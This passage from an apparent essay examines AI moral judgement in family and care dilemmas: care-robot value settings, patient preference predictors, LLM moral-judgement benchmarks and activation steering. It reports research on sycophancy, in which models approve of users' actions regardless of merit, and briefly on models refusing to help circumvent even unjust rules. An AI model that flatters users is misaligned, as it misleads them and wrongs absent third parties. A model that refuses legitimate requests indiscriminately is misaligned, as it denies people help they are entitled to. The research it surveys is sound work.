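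Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters on six versions of the problem. The medicine was of low importance (such as a painkiller), medium importance (blood-pressure tablets) or high importance (insulin), and the resident had already missed either two doses or none. All four robots reported him at once if the medicine was insulin, or if he had missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, as the stored judgements recommended. They differed in the milder cases. When he refused a painkiller and had missed no earlier doses, a robot with a strong preference for autonomy and a high tolerance for risk reminded him twice more and then logged the refusal. A more cautious robot that also favoured autonomy just kept reminding him. One that favoured wellbeing reminded him once more and then told the care worker.

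Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, taking each robot's character into account, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot with moderate settings that kept asking a resident to take a painkiller after two missed doses. One ethicist also thought the robots that favoured autonomy should sometimes have overridden the stored expert judgements.

The simulation shows that the settings change a robot's behaviour in a fairly predictable direction. It can't show that any setting suits a particular person, because the simulated resident always refused in the same way and had no reasons for refusing. Ramanayake and Nallur also imagine care facilities choosing the settings, so a cautious facility could impose its priorities on a resident who doesn't share them. They point out that no combination of the three settings would make the robot strict about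 painkillers and lenient about blood-pressure tablets. A resident who dreads pain and doesn't much want to live to ninety might prefer a robot that behaved that way.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A care robot can usually ask its user what he wants, but doctors often have to treat patients who can't answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

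In many countries, the person deciding for such a patient (the surrogate) is supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she were able. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" for this purpose in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of people like her. If most young women of S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that S would too.

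Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence, because even a correct prediction would come from facts about other women rather than from anything S herself believed. In response, Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised predictor called the P4. Engineers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of talks with her doctor and answers to questionnaires. They could repeat the medically relevant material during training so that it counted for more than her shopping history.

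The P4 would predict which treatments S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be about both. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. It could also show evidence, such as an old email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke.

### How well relatives predict

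Advocates of these predictors usually compare them with human surrogates. The standard figure for surrogates comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the review, which covered 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. The review included 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment that the patient needed to stay alive.

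The surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the review found that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% across studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. One of the older studies in it linked earlier conversations to better guesses, so the evidence on their effect is mixed.

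These percentages can be misleading when most patients give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a scenario in which the patient had suffered a stroke and could have a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The surrogates' kappa for this scenario was 0.18.

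### Tests of the predictors

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues describe the first patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. They trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

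This result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea more clearly than it supports the P4, because even the demographic model did better than people's partners. The third model was personalised only in that it used more survey answers. The 70.6% should be read as cautiously as the surrogates' 68%, because what it shows depends on how many participants wanted CPR.

Language models have achieved similar scores by learning from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on 50 synthetic patients. They generated the patients' answers from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose between two treatments 48 times. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a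 patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% after 5 choices, little better than chance, and 64% after 10, with little improvement after that. It was less accurate when the two treatments differed less obviously, which is when a family would most want help.

A much higher figure comes from a study in Singapore. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 41 to 68 train an AI agent as their proxy and then consider five situations in which they might need CPR. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives arguing at the bedside. Participants and agents agreed on 86.7% of the decisions. But participants knew what the agent had recommended and could be persuaded by it. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking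 for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the figure as a measure of success, since people may have gone along with the agent. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time.

People's satisfaction with such agents is also weak evidence that the agents represent them well. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 10 of 12 participants who had helped design an agent strongly agreed that it represented their preferences well. According to the paper's subtitle, taking part may lead people to trust the agent too much.

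Nobody had completed and formally tested a full P4 by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that this model had the whole interview in its prompt when it answered. A P4 would instead be trained on years of emails, and she expects it to do worse.

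Marchegiani also doubts that a P4 would be useful. If S once wrote about tube feeding, her family can read what she wrote, see when she wrote it, and judge whether she was joking. Training a model on the text destroys that context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and may still sound like her. Marchegiani would rather have software that searches S's writings and shows her family the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those that support a treatment and those that oppose it.

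Her proposal seems safer for a decision this serious, because a family can question a passage more easily than a prediction. But it may not make prediction unnecessary. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written for years about her faith, her fear of being a burden and an aunt she visited in a nursing home. Software can retrieve all of this, but someone still has to work out what it implies, and S's husband and parents already disagree. A model's estimate might help them if they could see which passages it used and how uncertain it was.

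### When the crisis comes

Both the moral avatar and the predictors rely on what people say in calm moments about situations they have never experienced. The father may tell his robot that he would rather lie on the floor than have strangers in the house, then feel differently after ten minutes there. People also change their minds over longer periods. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably.

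Advance choices can also depend on mistaken beliefs. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* analysed answers from 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the Swiss part of the survey that Starke and colleagues later used. Those who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, hospital patients whose doctors discussed the expected outcomes with them were 37% more likely to choose not to be resuscitated, and they felt less uncertain about their decision. A model that perfectly predicts people's uninformed answers will therefore be wrong about what some people would want if they understood the odds.

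Earp and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, including written instructions and asking the family. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of someone who can no longer form them, and a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would compare predictions from older data with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. A care robot's predictions are easier to check because small crises recur. After the father's first fall, the robot can ask whether it should have called someone sooner.

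A value profile records a person's choices, but when his calm answer differs from a later one, it can't settle which should count. If he stops wanting CPR because he has learned how rarely it works, his later answer is better. If he begs for an ambulance in a panic that he foresaw and asked others to ignore, his earlier answer may deserve more weight.

The questions may also influence the values they are supposed to reveal. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo worries that someone who adopts a machine's wording may adopt its position too. If Chang is right that people sometimes have to commit to one of two options that are on a par, someone may first make that commitment while responding to a scenario. This is a good reason to have the conversation, but designers should avoid wording that favours one answer.

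### From what she would choose to what is right

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on that decision. A predictor addresses only the factual question. Even if we knew for certain that S would refuse tube feeding, concluding that her doctors should stop would require a further premise, such as that people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies.

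Many people accept that premise in medicine, and it is why the prediction matters morally, but not everyone decides that way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Greater accuracy would not address their objection.

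Some critics accept the premise but think that a correct prediction is not enough to respect the patient. Starke and Jox, who later built their own predictor, argued that a language model could not understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a grandfather has told his family that he would refuse treatment in a long coma, they can respect his wish without knowing why he holds it. This reply is fair when the patient has stated a wish. His reasons matter more when the model has to apply his views to a situation he never considered, because they determine whether the wish covers it.

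The moral premise is much weaker outside medicine. Suppose a model had read all the daughter's emails before she went abroad and predicted, with 90% confidence, that she would turn down the post, as she had two others. She might be asking for advice because she had begun to doubt those decisions. Surrogates predict S's choice because S can no longer deliberate, but the daughter still can, and a forecast of her conclusion gives her no reason to reach it. The same problem limits Gogoshin's Hal, whose skill is predicting what Adam will do.

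In Misselhorn's scenarios, users say what the machine should do, so they can state values that they don't always live up to. Purchases and browsing histories, which Earp and colleagues would consider using with permission, also record lapses. A man who buys whisky every Friday may wish that he didn't, and a model that learned his priorities from his receipts might rank drinking higher than he does.

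### What the user owes to others

A profile of one person's values leaves out other people's claims on that person. Misselhorn limits the avatar to situations that mainly affect its user, where the claims of others are secondary. She also suggests that a robot with a single user needn't consider the wellbeing of his family and friends, since most of them can look after themselves. This is reasonable when the robot is deciding how often to disturb its user. But if he smokes in bed in a block of flats, his neighbours have a claim too, however highly he ranks his independence.

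Earp and colleagues point out that most people care about their families, and that this concern already shapes their wishes about treatment. A good profile would therefore include it. The father's profile might show that he would put up with a lot of discomfort to spare his daughter worry. But what he owes her doesn't depend on how much he cares. If he were selfish, an accurate profile would give her interests almost no weight, and a robot that followed it would treat her as badly as he did.

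Designers could add limits that no user can change, as Misselhorn does for preferences that involve injuring people. Rules against injury are fairly easy to state, but most of what relatives owe one another is harder to list. Suppose the father promised to tell his daughter about any serious fall, because she had accepted the post on that condition. He falls and tells the robot to keep quiet. When she phones, he sounds cheerful, and she asks the robot how he has been. His profile ranks privacy first. A profile of the daughter might show that she values honesty above almost everything else, but the robot would then have two rankings and no way to choose between them, because neither includes the promise.

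## How language models judge when relationships change

A language model could take the father's promise into account as soon as someone mentioned it. The daughter could describe it in her own words without scoring it, and no designer would have to put promises on a list of values first, as earlier programs required.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar writes that he mostly thought technical machine ethics was a waste of time, because until about 2022 no system came close to the perception that even basic moral skill requires. Language models changed his mind. Because these models can take almost any dilemma described in ordinary words, researchers can now test how good their answers are. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that did this, and the number doubled about every 14 months. Three-quarters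 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as crowd-workers' answers.

A model's agreement with a crowd is weak evidence about how it judges personal dilemmas, for the reasons LaCroix gave. A more informative test is to change one relationship in a case, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. Two studies from 2026 did this.

### Replacing a stranger with a relative

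Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, introduced a set of dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a familiar moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". In one base scenario, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer used a language model to write up to three variations of each scenario, then reviewed them by hand:

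- A consequentialist variation states what breaking the rule would achieve. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- An emotional variation describes the suffering vividly. The hostages scream and plead for help on a recording.
- A relational variation replaces a stranger with someone close. The hostages are "your family".

The final set has 302 base scenarios, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer gave them to 22 models from six companies, the newest of which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered each version 60 times. The researchers varied the wording of the question and the order of the two actions, so that a preference for whichever option came first would cancel out. The proportion of answers that chose to break the rule gave a probability, and the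 effect of a variation is the difference between two such probabilities:

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | base scenario)

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people and applied the same formula to their answers. People chose to break the rule 56.8% of the time in the base scenarios and 69% of the time in the relational variations, a shift of 0.122, or about 12 percentage points.

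In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it in each kind of variation, mostly by 5 to 15 points. On average, stated consequences had the largest effect and relationships the smallest. GPT-5.1 shifted by 5.3 points for consequences and 4.7 for relationships, while Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, shifted by 17.5 and 6.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, responded most to emotion and relationships. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B shifted slightly less for relationships when allowed to reason before answering.

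Larger models shifted more when a relative was involved. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters shifted by about 3 points, and the two largest DeepSeek models by almost 11. But the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to follow the rule more strictly than their predecessors and respond less to context.

The scenarios cover some moral rules much better than others. There are 49 relational variations about killing and 34 about breaking the law, but only three about breaking a promise. In all of them, the relative is the person who would benefit if someone broke the rule. The daughter's choice is different because she can help her father without breaking any law, and her duty comes from her relationship to him. A model might respond to scenarios about kidnapped relatives as people do and still misjudge how much a daughter owes a frail parent.

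### How people's answers moved

Each survey participant saw one version of each of 20 scenarios and was told to follow their first intuition. Relationships shifted their choices by 12.2 points, emotion by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3, the reverse of the order found in most models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people weigh consequences more when they deliberate, and the instructions discouraged deliberation. The order among people is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for relationships (5 to 19 points) and consequences (4 to 13) overlap. Most participants were under 35, and 86% had a European cultural background.

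A model that agreed with people about the base scenarios did not necessarily change its judgments when they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the base scenarios. But when the relationship changed, the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.28, where 1 means that the relationship mattered most to both in the same scenarios and 0 means no connection. GPT-5.1 agreed on 45% of the base scenarios, and its correlation was 0.03. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the models, but these figures give no reason to assume that a model with sensible general views will respond to relationships as people do. People shifted most when the relationship turned an onlooker into a carer, for instance when breaking a law would help a parent. Many models shifted less or irregularly in these scenarios.

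The survey also gives some idea of how much people differ. On Sauter and Schirmer's estimates, a typical participant facing a typical scenario would break the rule with a probability of 0.61, rising to 0.75 if a relative was involved. The same estimates imply that, without a relative involved, the probability would be about 0.73 for someone one standard deviation more willing to break rules and about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation less willing. Differences between participants therefore mattered roughly as much as whether a relative was involved. Person-dependence is a claim about these differences, but comparing a model with the average participant hides them.

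### Reporting a parent

The second study concerns loyalty to someone who has done wrong. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), each prompt describes a person who witnesses an offence by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The offences are assault, fraud and burglary, at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud is padding a travel expense by 20 dollars, and the worst is padding a department's travel budget by 20,000 dollars with fabricated paperwork. The prompt then asks one of three questions:

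- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

The researchers used 27 prompts for each combination of question, severity and closeness, for a total of 1,296 (3 × 4 × 4 × 27). They gave these prompts to six models released in 2024 or 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1.

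On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and about as often that they would report. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. These predictions depended heavily on how close the offender was to the witness, and the models used more words about loyalty to explain them as closeness increased. Closeness had little effect on the answers about what was right. In one case, a witness finds that a best friend has broken into a house to steal valuables. o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act. When asked what people do, it predicted that loyalty would keep them silent.

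The study calls this gap an inconsistency, but it is not contradictory to think that people often fail to do what they should. A woman who believed most people would shield a brother but reported her own would be acting on principle. The gap would be a practical problem if a model advised people to report their relatives without warning them how hard it would be.

The wording of the third question also makes its answers hard to interpret. The offender is the *witness's* parent, but the question is whether "you" report the offence. A model that answers yes may be answering as an outsider, who has no family loyalty to overcome.

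The researchers also did not compare the predictions with what people actually do. Four annotators assessed 80 of the cases, and the models' answers ranked those cases in much the same order as the annotators' did, with an average correlation of 0.94. But the annotators judged whether each offence *should* be reported, not whether anyone would report it.

Further tests on four versions of OLMo, an openly available model, suggest that the gap depends on how developers train a model. One version rated reporting as right in 58% of cases but predicted that people would report in 75%, reversing the gap. For another version, the figures were 84% and 11%.

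### Whether partiality is a mistake

A model can share people's partiality towards their relatives and still be wrong, so the absence of that partiality is not necessarily a defect. Suppose the daughter's brother beat a man so badly that the man needed hospital treatment. The man's injuries are as bad as if a stranger had caused them, and he has the same claim to protection. A model that recommends reporting the brother gives a defensible answer, and many people would agree with it even if they doubted that they could follow it.

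The same answer is harder to defend if her father has padded an expense claim by 20 dollars. Most people would want her to speak to him first, and perhaps to make him pay the money back. A yes-or-no question rules out this option, just as trolley cases rule out looking for a compromise. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* also points to moral traditions, including parts of Indian philosophy, that treat the duties of a particular role or relationship as moral duties in their own right. Someone from such a tradition might think the models' answers neglect a duty, even if others think they rightly avoid favoritism.

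A model may give a defensible answer for a poor reason. Lazar describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked models to help users get around rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Claude and Gemini distinguished somewhat better. Sauter and Schirmer found something similar in scenarios with explicit commands, such as a soldier's order to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three variations greatly changed people's judgements in these scenarios but hardly changed the models'. The high reporting rates may therefore come partly from a general tendency to side with rules rather than from a judgement about what victims are owed.

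Human partiality is open to a similar doubt. The 12-point shift could mean that people recognise a special obligation to their families, or only that they excuse more when their own families benefit. For this reason, Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgement as the ideal. Replacing "a stranger" with "your father" cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would also vary what sort of father he was and what his child had promised him. If a model gave the same extra weight to a loving father and a violent one, it would be treating fatherhood as a reason that always has the same weight, which is the atomism that Dancy rejects.

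Developers may be able to adjust a model's partiality even if nobody knows the right amount. Sauter and Schirmer tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read a base scenario and then the relational variation, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over 106 scenarios, giving more weight to those where the variation had changed the answer most. The result was a direction that roughly represents "someone close is involved". They could then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it processed a new scenario.

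Without adjustment, the relational shift in the test scenarios was about 5.8 points. Each unit of adjustment changed it by about 1.7 points, so the fitted line runs from roughly −3 points at the lowest setting to 14 at the highest. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points at most. Sauter and Schirmer imagine a legal system with low sensitivity to relationships and a personal assistant with more. Somebody would have to choose the setting. If a company fixed how much its users' families should count, Misselhorn's objection to experts who fix a patient's weights would apply to it too.

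### Recognising what matters

Language models look better in tests of how well they recognise and reason about the considerations in a case, whatever conclusion they reach. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, judging their importance, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing missing information. On typical research vignettes, models generally did better than people without expert training, but their results fell relative to people's when the researchers added irrelevant detail. The study had only twelve cases, and Lazar, one of its authors, now doubts how much weight to give human raters, who may favour longer or more polished answers.

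In July 2026, some of the same researchers published *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger test that needs no raters. They generated 1,000 vignettes, a quarter of them about relationships between individuals, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, to list the morally relevant features of each one. They then repeated the request after adding an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat transcript. A model that recognises the morally relevant features should produce much the same list each time.

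The researchers compared the lists using software that converts text into numbers and measures how similar two passages are in meaning. Lists for unrelated vignettes had an average similarity of 0.61. Lists for the same vignette with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

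As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a stable list may still be a bad one. A model that answered "honesty, harm and respect" to everything would score perfectly. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a study in which incidental emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that study. Models may therefore recognise the same considerations with and without a distraction but weigh them differently. The daughter could get different recommendations, with similar lists of reasons, depending on what she had been chatting about beforehand.

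*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning in more detail, using 23,018 criteria that 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote for judging answers to 1,000 scenarios. In most scenarios, the model advises a person, such as a user who asks whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. An answer scores 100 only if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

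This method doesn't require a single correct verdict. When philosophers wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the scenarios, the two sets received almost the same average score. Strong models scored roughly 60 to 70. Models also favoured certain moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which gives the daughter's father no more weight than any other man. This is consistent with most models being more sensitive to stated consequences than to relationships, though neither finding explains the other.

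Zhu and Lazar thought that a score of 70 was hard to interpret, because the philosophers had written criteria while the models had written essays. An essay can be good without mentioning everything that a philosopher might list. In June 2026 they reported giving the models the philosophers' task. For 100 scenarios, each model wrote its own criteria, and the usual automated judge checked how many of the philosophers' points these covered, counting the more important ones for more:

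| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its criteria (%) | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models also listed considerations that the philosophers had left out. In a comparison of 11 models on another 100 scenarios, considerations raised only by a model outnumbered those raised only by the philosophers by 2.26 to 1. Some of the low scores for ordinary answers came from unclear criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria did not meet the benchmark's requirement of generality, and rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

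Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered almost as many of the philosophers' considerations as Claude Opus 4.6, yet its ordinary answers scored 17 points lower. Listing what might matter seems fairly easy for a language model, possibly because a long list will include most of what an expert would mention. Deciding which considerations matter most in this case and building an answer around them is harder. The daughter can probably think of ten considerations by herself, so she mainly needs help with the harder task. The better models' higher scores suggest that they can give more of that help.

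Lazar concludes that judging single written cases well is "solved or solvable". He expects that developers could train models to use the considerations already in the models' criteria when giving ordinary answers. There is good evidence that models can recognise relevant considerations, but less that they can weigh them well. None of these tests systematically changed a relationship to see whether the model's reasons changed appropriately.

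Some researchers would hesitate to call even this moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate good moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. An adviser might be useful without meeting that stronger standard, but stable commitments matter to anyone who asks for advice more than once.

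### Beyond the single written case

Lazar thinks that coherence across cases is now the main difficulty. He and his colleagues tested it with sets of seven statements that differ only in the amount of something that matters. In an invented example, the statements might say that one, five, twenty or more lonely people receive a weekly visitor. The researchers had the model choose many times between each statement and an unrelated one, perhaps about a donation to a museum, and counted how often it chose the statement from the set. A model that treats more visits as better should choose the statements with more visits at least as often as those with fewer.

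The best models met this standard 70% to 80% of the time. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, met it 10% of the time. Models were more coherent on subjects close to those their developers had probably covered in assistant training. Lazar suspects that the assistant's character may not extend far beyond those subjects, but his team had not yet tested this explanation.

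An incoherent adviser could give the daughter a sensible answer about her father and later give her friend an equally sensible answer that ranks the same duties in the opposite order, and neither woman would notice anything wrong. Lazar points out that current models can easily produce a justification for either side, so coherence is one of the few signs that a justification reflects what determines the model's answers. The strongest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their successors may well be more coherent.

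A care robot also has to find the relevant details itself, because nobody writes the case down for it. In the father's living room, the evidence of a fall might be a bruised wrist or a chair he no longer uses, among hundreds of irrelevant details. An earlier study, EgoNormia, tested models on frames from first-person videos and found that they were far worse than people at recognising which social norms applied. Lazar's team thought many of its multiple-choice questions had no clear right answer, and they labelled 190 video clips themselves with the relevant features, the reasons these might support and a sensible course of action. They had no human scores for comparison, and Lazar makes no definitive claim about how well models reason from video.

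Written scenarios avoid this problem only because someone has already selected the relevant details. Graff made the same complaint about older systems, and Lazar agrees that anyone who reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. The scenarios in *MoReBench* average 195 words. Snoswell and colleagues found only one of 69 papers in which a model had to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. They compare the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

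Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. A model that answers at once has to rely on what the daughter chose to include, and she may have left out the promise to her mother because she would rather not think about it.

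## When the machine hears only one side

Suppose the daughter also tells the model that her brother does nothing for their father and has visited twice this year. She asks whether it would be wrong to take the post and leave their father to him. Everything she writes is true. But she doesn't mention that her brother once offered to take their father in and that she refused, and she doesn't know that their father has been telling him to stay away. From her account, the model could reasonably conclude that her brother has neglected his share of the work. It may have weighed every reason in her message correctly and still have wronged her brother, who had no chance to answer.

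Better moral reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because it can't supply facts that nobody has mentioned. It may even make the problem worse by producing a more convincing case against the brother. Tests that use complete written cases can't detect the problem, because those cases contain no facts beyond the written account.

People can give a one-sided account without lying. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research on couples who experienced the same argument very differently, though they believed they understood each other. People also overestimate how well readers will pick up the tone of their messages. If the daughter pasted in her chats with her brother, the model would have his words but might still mistake what he meant.

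A model given only one side may lack facts the other person would have mentioned. It may also be sycophantic, tending to approve of what its user says or does regardless of merit. Sycophancy would be a fault even if the account were complete, and researchers have measured it far more often than the effect of missing facts.

### How often models approve of users' actions

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The journal version (2026), published in *Science*, added a third experiment. The researchers gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7:

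- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues studied. In all of them, the top comment judged the poster to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

On the advice requests, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. The rates for the advice requests and harmful actions count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the advice requests, that was a median of 885 replies per model, less than a third of the total, though Cheng and colleagues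 found the same pattern when they included the rest.

The Reddit figure probably overstates sycophancy. People score 0% there only because the researchers selected posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, so every honest difference of opinion counts against the model. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people about similar posts. Even when both Reddit's top comment and the reply shown had blamed the poster, 27% of the time participants thought the poster was not in the wrong. But Reddit's readers also had only the poster's story and found enough in it to blame the poster, so a model that misses this is failing to use what the user has told it.

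### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or blamed them. In a third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as justified or as unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Those who received approval differed from those who received blame as follows:

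| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also preferred the approving model. After the live chat, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may help explain why users became less willing to make amends.

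The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from blame. In the live chats, the model took its assigned side whatever the user had done, and nobody knew who had been right. The results therefore show that people move towards the verdict they hear. A model that blamed the daughter unfairly might persuade her to apologise for something that was her brother's fault. The harm from approval is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured intentions, and some participants may not have acted on them.

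Some users act on a model's verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me" across 15 to more than 200 exchanges, then ended relationships because of the answers. These were severe cases, so they don't show how common such decisions are. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study of young American adults, used a chatbot's agreement as backing before he confronted someone, and suggested that the two of them ask the chatbot together. The daughter's brother might face a similar verdict based on an account he has never seen.

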